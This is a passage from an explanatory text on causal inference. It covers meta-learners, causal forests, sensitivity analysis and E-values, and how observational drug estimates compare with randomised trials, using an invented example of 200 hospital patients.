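Each model is reasonable on its own, but together they would lead a hospital to give the useless drug to severely ill patients and withhold it from mildly ill ones. Nie and Wager describe the same problem with penalised linear regressions. The T-learner does best when outcomes with and without treatment follow quite different patterns, so that data from one group helps little in predicting outcomes for the other.

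**The X-learner** uses each group to fill in the missing outcomes of the other. It takes four steps:

1. Fit m₁ and m₀, as in the T-learner.
2. Estimate an effect for each person. For a treated person this is Y − m₀(X), and for an untreated one it is m₁(X) − Y.
3. Fit a model that predicts these effects from X among the treated, and another among the untreated.
4. Average the two models' predictions, giving the one from the untreated a weight of e(X) and the one from the treated a weight of 1 − e(X).

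With the useless drug, the X-learner estimates effects for treated patients by comparing their real outcomes with predictions from the accurate model of the 1,000 untreated, so these effects average within one point of zero. The effects for untreated patients rely on the poor model of the 40 treated, but they get a weight of only 4%. After the same regularisation in step 3, the final estimates are zero for both kinds of patient. Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner as a rule of thumb, unless the analyst strongly believes that the treatment mostly does nothing. They found that none of the three methods was best in every simulation. The X-learner depends on its outcome models, since the propensity score only sets the weights of the two estimates and doesn't correct either of them.

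**The DR-learner** (for doubly robust) first fits m₁, m₀ and e with cross-fitting. It then calculates a *pseudo-outcome* for each person:

φ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + A × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − A) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Finally, it fits a model that predicts φ from X. *Three-way Cross-Fitting and Pseudo-Outcome Regression for Estimation of Conditional Effects* (2023) defines a pseudo-outcome as any variable that has the same average as the quantity of interest among people with the same X. For one person the value is meaningless. Here are the values for the severe patients:

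| Severe patients | Number | φ, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, died | 36 | +54 |
| Treated, survived | 44 | −71 |
| Untreated, died | 12 | −215 |
| Untreated, survived | 8 | +285 |

The average over the 100 patients is −15, the correct effect, even though no drug can change a risk by 285 points. With the bad outcome model that predicts 37% and 20% for everybody, the pseudo-outcomes still average −15 for severe patients and −5 for mild ones. The drawback is the large values, which come from the untreated severe patients, whose weight is 5, and grow as overlap gets weaker.

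*Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) proves that the doubly robust method's squared error is at most on the order of the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error we would get by fitting the final model to each person's true effect, if we could observe it. The second is the product of the squared errors of the propensity and outcome models. Kennedy also simulates 1,000 people, a treatment that does nothing, and an outcome that follows a jagged curve. People on the left half of the curve have a 10% chance of treatment, and people on the right half have a 90% chance. A T-learner's model of the treated smooths the curve too much on the left, where few people were treated, and its model of the untreated smooths it too little on the right, where few went untreated. Subtracting one model from the other produces a complicated effect that doesn't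 exist. Over 500 simulations, the doubly robust method's squared bias was about a hundred times smaller than the T-learner's. The example favours the doubly robust method because the treatment effect is much simpler than the outcome, which Kennedy expects to be common.

**The R-learner** (for residuals, and for the economist Peter Robinson) starts from the kind of model that hospitals already have. It fits m(X), the risk under current care, and the propensity score e(X), again with cross-fitting. Then it looks for the effect function τ(X) that minimises

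Σ [ (Y − m(X)) − (A − e(X)) × τ(X) ]²

For severe patients, the risk of death under current care is 48% and the propensity, or probability of treatment, is 0.8. Treated patients got 0.2 more treatment than expected and their death rate was 3 points lower than expected, so the estimated effect of treatment is −3/0.2 = −15 points. Untreated patients got 0.8 less treatment than expected and their death rate was 12 points higher, which gives the same estimate, 12/(−0.8) = −15. The same calculation gives −5 points for mild patients.

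Nie and Wager show that errors in the two starting models matter little if both are reasonably accurate. The analyst can also calculate this sum for held-out patients and use it to choose between versions of τ. Where nearly all patients received the same action, A − e(X) is close to zero, so these patients get little weight and the estimates don't become extremely large, as the DR-learner's can. But the estimated effect for these patients then depends mostly on other patients and the shape of the model for τ, which a doctor couldn't tell from the output.

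**Double machine learning** is a broader name for combining cross-fitting with formulas that are insensitive to small errors in the starting models, including the doubly robust one. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, introduce it with the R-learner's residuals and a single effect for everyone:

θ = Σ (A − e(X)) × (Y − m(X)) / Σ (A − e(X))²

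A model that predicts only the outcome can give a biased estimate of the treatment effect, because regularisation makes it miss part of the confounders' influence and the missed part ends up in the estimate. Predicting the treatment as well removes most of this bias.

For the 200 patients the formula gives −10 points, which matches the average effect partly by luck. The formula weights each group by e(X) × (1 − e(X)), which happens to be 0.16 for both severe and mild patients. If doctors had treated 95 of the 100 severe patients instead of 80, with the same death rates, the weight for severe patients would fall to 0.0475 and the estimate would be −7.3, although the average effect would still be −10. An analyst who believes that the effect varies between patients should use the doubly robust formula for the average.

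**Causal forests** change the algorithm itself. An ordinary decision tree splits people into groups with different outcomes, and a causal tree splits them into groups with different effects. In the simplest version, it estimates the effect in each final group, called a leaf, as the death rate of the treated minus that of the untreated. It chooses the split with the largest value of

(share of people in group 1) × (share in group 2) × (effect in group 1 − effect in group 2)²

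Splitting the 200 patients by severity gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25. The forest grows many trees on random parts of the data and averages their estimates. Wager and Athey (2015) proved in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that such forests can produce valid confidence intervals for each person's CATE.

The comparison in each leaf is fair only if the leaf is small enough for treatment to be as good as random inside it. Suppose the drug lowered the risk of death by exactly 10 points for both severe and mild patients. Splitting by severity would score zero, and a tree that stopped without making that split would leave both groups in one leaf, where the drug would appear to raise the risk by 20 points. Wager and Athey's trees keep splitting until the leaves are small. According to Nie and Wager, later versions of the forest use the R-learner's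 residuals to deal with confounding.

The intervals require *honest* trees, which use one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. A tree that uses the same patients for both tends to pick splits where chance has exaggerated the difference, so its estimates are exaggerated too. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, argue that honesty has become a default for poor reasons. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. The loss was largest when effects varied a lot and the dataset was big enough to show it. This is a good reason to test both versions when choosing whom to send a discount, but a hospital that has to state the uncertainty of an estimate has more reason to keep the honest version.

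Simulations have not settled which of these methods to use. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in favour of the X- and R-learners, while Kennedy's simulations favour the DR-learner over the X-learner. Tjandra and colleagues prefer the methods that model the effect directly when the analyst doubts the outcome models, and accept the S- and T-learners for their simplicity. Running several methods and checking where their estimates differ takes little extra work. If an S-learner finds no variation and a T-learner finds a great deal, the data are probably insufficient to determine how much the effect varies.

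### From an effect to a decision rule

An estimated effect becomes a decision rule once someone says what the action costs. If the drug's side effects are as bad as h extra points of risk, the rule is to treat a patient when

m₀(X) − m₁(X) > h

With h at two points, both severe and mild patients should get the drug. With h at eight, only the severe ones should.

If the drug is scarce, patients should be ranked by benefit per dose, which is the same as ranking them by total benefit when everyone needs the same amount. Suppose a severe patient needs four doses, a mild one needs one, and the hospital has 100. Treating 25 severe patients would prevent 3.75 deaths on average, while treating 100 mild patients would prevent 5.

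An analyst can also skip the effect estimates and search for the best rule directly. Let d(X) be 1 if a rule treats people with characteristics X and 0 if it doesn't. The average net gain from the rule is

(1/n) × Σ d(X) × (−φ − h)

where φ is the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome, with a minus sign because a fall in risk is a gain. The analyst calculates this for every rule the hospital would accept and picks the highest. The table shows the gain in deaths prevented among the 200 patients, after subtracting the side effects.

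| Rule | Side effects worth 2 points | Side effects worth 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat severe patients | 13 | 7 |
| Treat mild patients | 3 | −3 |
| Treat everybody | 16 | 4 |

Nie and Wager describe finding the best treatment rule as closely related to estimating the CATE but subtly different. Training a model to estimate effects accurately may focus it on distinguishing patients who would gain 20 points from those who would gain 40, although both should be treated. Searching for the best rule focuses on patients near the treatment threshold. It also lets the hospital limit the rule to a short checklist, or to characteristics that doctors know by the time they must decide.

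The rule doesn't need to use every variable in the adjustment. A patient's insurance may influence both treatment and survival, so the analyst has to include it in m₁, m₀ and e, but the rule for who gets the drug can leave it out. Kennedy credits earlier researchers with the idea of fitting the DR-learner's last model to only some of the characteristics, which gives the average effect among people who share those characteristics. If the doctor couldn't tell severe from mild cases when prescribing, the relevant effect would be 10 points for everybody, and with h at eight, treating everyone would be right.

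All of these calculations treat the estimates as exact, but with 200 patients they are imprecise. The standard error is about 12 points for the 15-point gain for severe patients, and about 14 points for the 10-point difference between severe and mild patients. The hospital would need roughly 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Using a dozen characteristics instead of one would make the groups smaller and the estimates noisier.

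Searching through noisy estimates for the patients who benefit most also exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a treatment lowers risk by five points in each of ten groups of patients, and each estimate has a standard error of six points. On average, the group that looks best will appear to have a 14-point reduction. Künzel and colleagues advise finding promising groups in one part of the data and checking them in another part or in a new experiment. A rule chosen for its high net gain should be checked in the same way.

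Whether to act on an uncertain estimate is partly a question of values. Wager and Athey suggest that someone deciding on a drug may want to test whether its expected benefit is smaller than its cost. A hospital could treat only when the whole confidence interval for the benefit lies above the cost, which would rule out the drug even for the severe patients. Or it could follow the best estimate, which does better on average if wrongly withholding the drug is as bad as wrongly giving it. The stricter rule makes much more sense for a new drug that might do unknown harm than for an old and safe one.

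Künzel and colleagues reanalysed a large voting experiment. Before a Michigan primary election in 2006, researchers sent 38,218 registered voters a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an update after the election. Another 191,243 people got no letter. The letters raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, and with this much data the S-, T- and X-learners gave similar estimates. Künzel and colleagues concluded that a campaign with a limited number of letters should send them to people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, a large group with the highest average effect. Among people who had voted only once, the X-learner identified a small number whom the letter seemed to make less likely to vote, and a campaign that knew only the average effect would have sent them letters too.

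## Testing effect estimates without a known answer

A hospital can test a model that predicts deaths by setting some patients aside, predicting their risks and counting how many died. It can't test an estimated treatment effect this way. The records show only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, so the hospital has no true effect to compare the estimate with.

Held-out patients can still test the models that go into the estimate. If a model of deaths among treated patients predicts badly for other treated patients, any effect calculated from it is unreliable. Shimoni, Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition*, stress that the reverse does not hold, so accurate predictions do not show that the effect estimate is reliable. Suppose doctors kept the drug from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty. If a model put severe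 patients' risk of death with the drug at 45%, that figure would be right for every new group of severe patients whom doctors chose to treat, but too low for those they did not treat.

When the true effect is unknown, analysts rely on indirect checks. Each can expose a particular kind of mistake, but an estimate can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Overlap

A sensible first step is to check whether the data contain a fair comparison. Shimoni and colleagues used American insurance records of 121,915 people diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis to estimate how drugs called TNF blockers affect the risk of anaemia, compared with other arthritis drugs. They fitted a propensity model to 263 characteristics and plotted the scores. Many treated patients had a score of 1, meaning that patients like them practically always got a TNF blocker. They had already taken one before the diagnosis, and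 such patients almost never switched. The researchers removed everybody who had taken an arthritis drug in the previous year, which left 92,496 patients and narrowed the question to the effect on people new to these drugs.

This is why a highly accurate propensity model is a warning sign. Among the two hundred invented patients, severity predicts who got the drug with an AUC of 0.80. If doctors had treated 99 of the 100 severe patients and one of the 100 mild ones, the AUC would be 0.99. That would be excellent for a model that predicts deaths, but here the estimated death rate of severe patients without the drug would depend on one untreated patient. In a randomised trial the AUC should be about 0.5, because treatment is assigned at random. Shimoni and colleagues got their most reliable estimates with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8.

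The next check is for balance, which means that weighting has made the treated and untreated groups similar. Before weighting, 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated are severe cases, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. After weighting, both figures are 50%. Analysts usually worry if any characteristic still has a gap above 0.1 standard deviations. In the arthritis study, every characteristic passed this check for the patients as a whole, but several failed among the 4,111 patients over 75 with cardiovascular disease. A model can therefore be good enough to estimate an average effect but not the effect in a particular subgroup.

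*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) recommends always publishing the propensity scores of both groups, along with the share of patients whose scores fall outside limits the analyst set in advance. It also warns that scores near 0 or 1 can come from chance or an overfitted model, and that a good-looking plot of the scores doesn't prove that every kind of patient could have received either treatment.

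### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment can't affect, or a treatment that can't affect the outcome. If the analysis still shows an effect, something other than the treatment produced it.

In flu vaccine studies, vaccinated people may be healthier than others because they look after themselves, or sicker because doctors urge the vaccine on patients with chronic diseases. The vaccine should have no effect in summer, when there is hardly any flu. *Spotlight influenza*, a study of elderly people in Finland, therefore repeated its analysis for hospital stays with respiratory infections outside the flu season. An apparent benefit then would have meant that the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups still differed in other ways. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) reviewed 23 flu vaccine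 studies that reported signs of such bias, and judged 19 of them to be at high risk of bias.

The control must also share the confounders the analyst is worried about. If we suspect that doctors kept our invented drug from frail patients, broken hips would be a good control, provided the drug doesn't affect falls. If treated patients break fewer hips than untreated patients of the same severity, frailty is probably distorting the death rates too. Hay fever wouldn't work here because frailty doesn't cause it.

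Passing a negative-control test is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) list three ways a biased study can still pass. The control outcome may be too rare to show anything, two biases may cancel out, or the control may share only some of the confounders. They want researchers to say beforehand what would count as no effect. They also cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should suffer from the same bias as the main result.

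Some analysts use dozens of negative controls, such as outcomes that a drug can't affect, to measure how far off their method usually is. If the estimates for fifty such outcomes cluster around a 10% reduction, then an estimated 10% reduction in deaths is no evidence that the drug works. Correcting for this error makes false alarms rarer but also misses more real effects, and it helps only if the estimates for the fifty outcomes have the same biases as the estimate for deaths.

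### Data with a planted answer

Tjandra and colleagues also recommend trying the method on an invented treatment that does nothing. One way to create one is to shuffle the drug labels among the severe patients and, separately, among the mild ones. The label still goes to 80 severe patients and 20 mild ones, but it has no effect on who dies. On average, 40% of the patients with the label will die, compared with 17% of those without it, and a method that adjusts properly for severity should report an average effect of zero over many shuffles. If it reports that the label helps severe patients and harms mild ones, as the T-learner did with the useless drug in the previous section, a similar pattern in the real data may be an artefact. Shuffling also breaks any link between the drug and frailty, so this test can't detect unrecorded confounders.

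To test whether a method can recover a known effect, analysts keep real patients' characteristics and treatments but generate the outcomes by computer, using a formula that contains the effect. Epidemiologists call this a *plasmode simulation*. The pension simulation in the previous section worked in much the same way and showed that some methods' 95% intervals missed the true effect too often. *Position* (2025) argues for more rigorous experiments of this kind and notes that the true effects of real treatments are rarely known.

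The analyst writes the formula that generates simulated data, so the choice of formula can bias the comparison between methods. A simulation with straight-line relationships, for example, will favour linear models. Shimoni and colleagues warn against assuming that a method that works on simulated data will also work on real patients, and they prefer to re-evaluate every method on the dataset at hand.

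### Agreement between estimators

Running several estimators on the same data is easy, and a large disagreement between them, as in the albumin study, clearly shows that something is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because the estimators all assume that the records contain every confounder. If the doctors of the two hundred patients had also avoided treating the frail ones, and the records did not include frailty, then standardisation, weighting and the doubly robust formula would all give the same wrong estimate.

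### Predicted and observed benefit in a trial

If a randomised trial of the treatment exists, analysts can use it to check whether the patients the model predicts will benefit most really do. They rank the trial's patients by predicted benefit, divide them into five equal groups and compare the two arms within each group, as *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) describes. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, the difference between the arms is an unbiased estimate of the group's average benefit.

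| Fifth of patients, by predicted benefit | Predicted fall in risk | Observed fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 points | 6 points |
| Second | 5 points | 8 points |
| Third | 10 points | 10 points |
| Fourth | 15 points | 12 points |
| Highest | 20 points | 14 points |

The model is right on average, but it exaggerates the differences between patients. A line through the five pairs of numbers has a slope of 0.4. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) interprets slopes below 1 as overfitting and slopes above 1 as underfitting. If the side effects were as bad as a three-point increase in risk, a doctor who followed this model would withhold the treatment from the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted benefit, even though it would have reduced their risk by six points.

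Models fitted to trials often predict harm where there is none. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) simulated trials of treatments that harmed nobody. In small and even medium-sized samples, models that let the effect vary between patients predicted harm for some of them.

The check needs a large trial. With 1,000 patients, each fifth has 100 people in each arm. If 30% die without treatment and 20% die with it, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table. With 5,000 patients, it would be 2.7 points.

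### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, trace the idea to the dispute over smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues answered a year later that the predisposition would then have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found believable.

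The *E-value* is a modern version of this calculation. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In our example the drug lowers the risk of death from 35% to 25%, a risk ratio of 0.71. Because this ratio is below 1, we first invert it to get 35/25 = 1.4. The E-value is 1.4 + √(1.4 × 0.4), or about 2.15. Among patients of the same severity, frailty could therefore account for the whole benefit if it were 2.15 times as common in the untreated group as in the treated group and also multiplied the risk of death by 2.15. Either association could be weaker if the other were stronger.

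Even a confounder that strong would usually explain only part of the benefit, because the formula describes the worst case, in which every untreated patient is frail. If 40% of the untreated and 19% of the treated were frail, correcting for frailty would move the risk ratio from 0.71 to 0.86, leaving about half of the drug's apparent benefit.

VanderWeele and colleagues also recommend reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 200 patients, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.46 to 1.10. It includes 1, so this E-value is 1 and no confounder is needed to cast doubt on the result. With 2,000 patients and the same death rates, the upper end of the interval would be 0.82 and the E-value would be 1.74.

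Whether 2.15 is large depends on what doctors knew but didn't record. One way to judge is to compare it with a recorded confounder. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplied the risk of death by at least six. A hidden confounder much weaker than severity could therefore account for the whole result, but only if it worked in the opposite direction, with doctors withholding the drug from the patients most likely to die. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that such comparisons can't rule out confounding. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example in which a researcher correctly judges how strong the hidden confounder is relative to a recorded one, but the comparison still understates the bias.

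### From a worry to a range

The *marginal sensitivity model* gives a range for the effect that allows for unmeasured confounding. It has one parameter, Λ (lambda). The analyst assumes that a patient's odds of treatment given everything relevant about the patient differ from the odds based on the records by a factor of at most Λ. When Λ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding.

Of the 100 severe patients, 80 got the drug and 20 didn't, and 12 of those 20 died. The recorded odds of treatment were 80 to 20, or 4, so with Λ = 2, one patient's true odds could be anything from 2 to 8. Inverse propensity weighting gives an untreated patient a weight of one plus these odds, so each of the 20 has a weight between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. To find the lowest possible death rate without the drug, we give the 12 patients who died the smallest weight, so that they count as 36. The weights must add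 up to 100, the number of severe patients, so the 8 survivors count as 64 and the death rate is 36%. Giving the survivors the smallest weight instead yields the highest possible rate, 76%. The same steps for the other three groups produce this table.

| Λ | Risk if everyone takes the drug | Risk if nobody does | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 35% | 10 points lower |
| 1.2 | 24% to 26% | 32% to 38% | 14 lower to 5 lower |
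| 1.5 | 23% to 28% | 27% to 41% | 18 lower to 1 higher |
| 2 | 22% to 30% | 23% to 44% | 22 lower to 7 higher |

The range first includes zero when Λ is about 1.44. For severe patients, this means that, in the worst case, unrecorded reasons only have to move the chance of getting the drug from 80% to somewhere between 73% and 85%. Seeing how a patient walks into the room could easily affect a doctor's decision that much.

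Tan, the statistician who introduced this model in 2006, knew that the weights must add up for each kind of patient, but thought it intractable to apply this rule in full when there are many kinds. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show how to apply it with a single constraint and prove that the range is then as narrow as the assumption allows. The earlier method of Zhao and colleagues leaves the rule out and gives ranges that are nearly always too wide, so an analyst could wrongly dismiss a solid result as fragile. Dorn and Guo also show, for outcomes that follow a bell curve, that effects are harder to overturn when they are large or when the recorded characteristics predict the outcome well. The table does not account for chance. Zhao and colleagues do so by recalculating the range on many random resamples of the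 patients.

### Does the E-value mislead?

Some critics worry that the E-value makes results look too secure, because dozens of weak confounders can add up to a strong one. Others think it makes sound studies look fragile, because adjusting for variables such as age and sex also removes much of the influence of related unmeasured factors. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that both criticisms are right, since the E-value is only the risk ratio in another form and contains no information about actual confounders.

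They tested it on the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, to see whether those who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers before their cancer diagnosis were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. They assumed that the 14 recorded confounders were the only ones, so that the risk ratio after adjusting for them, 1.15, was the true one. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, an error of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But for the 14 confounders together, the two associations that the E-value concerns were about 10 and 261. These numbers compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few patients have them. Someone who had guessed both associations correctly could have concluded only that the true risk ratio was at least 0.13, a bound too low to be informative.

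Researchers don't seem to change their minds because of the E-value either. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) examined 516 E-values from 87 papers. Sjölander and Greenland report that the median was 1.82 where the researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it likely. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) defend the method in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, pointing out that 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Both critics and defenders accept the E-value as a quick check when the concern is one known confounder that nobody measured, such as frailty in our example. It isn't much use for a long list of vague suspicions.

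### Hypotheses or findings

Tjandra and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that researchers should treat the results of causal machine learning on observational data as hypotheses, not findings. The checks then help researchers decide which hypotheses to test in a randomised trial or compare with what biologists know about the mechanism.

The beta carotene research that Zhao and colleagues recount supports this position. A 1990 review concluded that observational data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene (interval 3% to 36%). Zhao and colleagues think the most likely reason for the conflict is that people who take vitamins are healthier and better off, and that the earlier studies didn't adjust for this enough. Even careful emulations of trials agree only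 moderately with the trials, with a correlation of 0.58 in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*.

An obvious objection is that this standard would also rule out decisions for which no trial is possible. *Position* notes that researchers can't randomly assign harmful treatments to patients. Nobody could have randomly assigned teenagers to smoke for forty years, yet doctors were right to warn against cigarettes. Declining to use an estimate isn't neutral either, because doctors who ignore the figures for our invented drug will go on giving it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, based on untested beliefs.

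The reply shows that people must sometimes act on a hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis any better supported. The evidence against smoking was unusually strong, since smoking's risk ratio of nine has an E-value of about 17.5, compared with 2.15 for the drug. Most effects that hospitals, courts and lenders care about are closer in size to the drug's. A trial of the drug with about 650 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 35% to 25%, so hospitals that could run one together would have little excuse for relying on the records alone.

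## How often observational estimates agree with randomised trials

A randomised trial of the same question comes much closer to confirming an observational estimate than the checks in the previous section, which can only reveal errors. Researchers have therefore estimated many effects from ordinary records and compared them with trial results, as Doutreligne and colleagues did for albumin. A single match may be luck, but dozens of comparisons show how often estimates that assume no unmeasured confounding agree with trials.

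### Thirty-two drug trials repeated in insurance claims

The US Food and Drug Administration funded RCT-DUPLICATE, a project to find out whether studies of insurance claims would have led to the same conclusions as randomised trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results for 32 drug trials, 30 of them finished and two still running when the work began. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied the trial as closely as claims data allowed, and registered it publicly before comparing outcomes. They then compared people who had just started each drug, matching them on propensity scores based on more than 100 characteristics. Four of the results follow, as hazard ratios with 95% intervals.

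| Trial | Trial result | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87) | 0.9 |
| DAPA-CKD (kidney disease) | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.72) | 0.41 | 0.80 (0.52 to 1.26) | 1.1 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 3.2 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23) | 5.5 |

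In LEADER, the raw comparison suggested that the drug cut the risk by 43%. Matching reduced the estimate to 18%, close to the trial's 13%. In IMPACT, the treatment helped in the trial but appeared to do harm in the claims data.

The team scored each pair on three measures. *Significance agreement* means both results support the same conclusion, such as a clear benefit. *Estimate agreement* means the claims estimate falls inside the trial's 95% interval. *Agreement within chance* means the gap between the two estimates is less than 1.96 standard errors. LEADER meets all three. DAPA-CKD meets only the last. Its claims estimate is so imprecise that chance could explain the difference between a 39% and a 20% reduction.

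Across all 32 pairs, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.82 (interval 0.64 to 0.91). Significance agreement was 75%, estimate agreement was 66%, and agreement within chance was 75%. If both methods had measured the same effects without bias, about 95% of the differences between paired estimates would have been within chance.

The correlation is sensitive to outliers. Leaving out one or two outlying pairs moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The RECORD1 trial found a hazard ratio of 0.25, a far larger effect than in any other trial, and the matching claims study found 0.17. Such an extreme pair raises the correlation a great deal but gives little information about drugs with ordinary effects.

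After seeing the results, the team split the trials into 16 whose design they could copy closely and 16 whose design they could not. The correlation between observational and trial estimates was 0.93 for the close copies and 0.53 for the others. The two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain in 88% of the close copies and 69% of the others.

Some of the failures would have misled doctors. Insurance claims don't record who took a placebo, so the team's comparison group was people starting another drug that should not affect the outcome. For three diabetes trials, that drug came from an older and much cheaper class. The trials found no heart benefit from the new drugs, with hazard ratios between 0.98 and 1.02. The claims studies found apparent benefits of 10%, 11% and 19%, and all three confidence intervals for the hazard ratio excluded 1. The team had expected some bias, because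 claims contain little information about income and patients on expensive drugs are probably better off. Even so, results like these could count as partial agreement, because the trials had set out to show only that the drug was no worse than placebo.

Negative controls would not have caught most of the errors. The team tested 35 outcomes whose relation to the drugs was already known, and 29 came out as expected. Four of the five emulations that differed most from their trials passed their control tests, and five of the six unexpected control results came from emulations that agreed well with their trials.

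Predicting the results of the two unfinished trials was a stricter test, because nobody could adjust the analysis to fit a known answer. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the hazard ratio predicted from claims data was 0.91, and the trial later found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial, the prediction was 1.35 and the result was 1.28. Both predictions were close, but the confidence interval for PRONOUNCE ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of predictions would have agreed with the result.

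Analysts' choices also changed the answers. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in their project slides *Emulating randomized clinical trials with non-randomized real-world evidence studies*, describe two cases in which other researchers had studied a similar question using the same data. In one, a trial of blood pressure drugs called ONTARGET had found a hazard ratio of 1.0. RCT-DUPLICATE got 0.8 and the other team got 1.0. Results could also differ between databases. For an osteoporosis drug that had cut fractures by more than half in its trial (a hazard ratio of 0.44), one database gave 0.43 and another gave 1.33.

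Trials don't always agree with each other either. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE tested the same blood thinner with virtually identical designs but gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12. The corresponding claims studies gave 0.75 and 0.67. The two EINSTEIN-PE estimates count as a disagreement, though the trial's estimate may have been the wrong one.

### Why some pairs disagreed

A claims study can reach a different result from a trial without being biased, because it may answer a slightly different question. Heyard, Held and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs (*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, 2023). The gaps between the paired results varied 1.9 times as widely as chance alone would produce. Three features of the trials accounted for nearly all of the excess variation.

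Some treatments began in hospital, but claims don't list the drugs that patients receive there. The claims studies could therefore start only when patients collected a prescription after discharge, whereas in trials of drugs for heart patients, much of the benefit came in the first days.

Some inhaler trials made patients stop their usual treatment on entry. The slides reproduce an example by Suissa and colleagues in which a combination of two drugs is compared with one of them alone. The example assumes that the combination causes 32% more serious asthma events, 58 against 44, and that half of the patients in each group were already taking the second drug. Those patients have to stop the second drug if they are assigned to the single-drug group. If stopping raises their risk by 50%, their 22 events become 33, the group's total rises from 44 to 55, and the trial's ratio is 58 to 55, or 1.05,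 instead of 1.32. A claims study of people who start one treatment or the other wouldn't include this effect.

**Effects that take time.** In its trial, an osteoporosis drug had a hazard ratio for hip fracture of 0.75 at 18 months and 0.59 at 36 months. Patients in ordinary care stop taking their drugs sooner than trial participants do. The claims study covered about 18 months and also found a hazard ratio of 0.75.

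For some decisions, the claims study addresses the more relevant question. A doctor whose patients usually stop taking the osteoporosis drug after a year and a half should expect the smaller benefit estimated in that study.

Heyard and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They tried all 1,024 combinations of ten features on 29 pairs. Only two of those pairs involved treatment that began in hospital, and only two had delayed effects, so an effect attributed to either feature could easily be due to something else peculiar to two trials.

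In their model, the gaps in the 19 pairs with none of the three features varied no more than would be expected by chance, but the claims studies' hazard ratios were on average about 11% lower than the trials'. This made the drug under test look better than it was. Because there was no excess variation, the difference looks like a bias that most of the claims studies shared. A drug with no effect would tend to appear to cut the risk by about a tenth, which is roughly what happened with the diabetes trials.

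### Cancer trials in a national registry

Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, took 141 randomised trials cited in American cancer guidelines and repeated each trial's survival comparison using a national registry of cancer patients. The trials included 85,118 patients in total, and the registry analyses included more than 1.3 million.

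| Method | Registry estimate inside the trial's interval | Same verdict on significance | Correlation with the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56% | 41% | 0.17 |
| Regression on patient and tumour characteristics | 70% | 46% | 0.26 |
| Weighting by propensity score | 64% | 45% | 0.25 |

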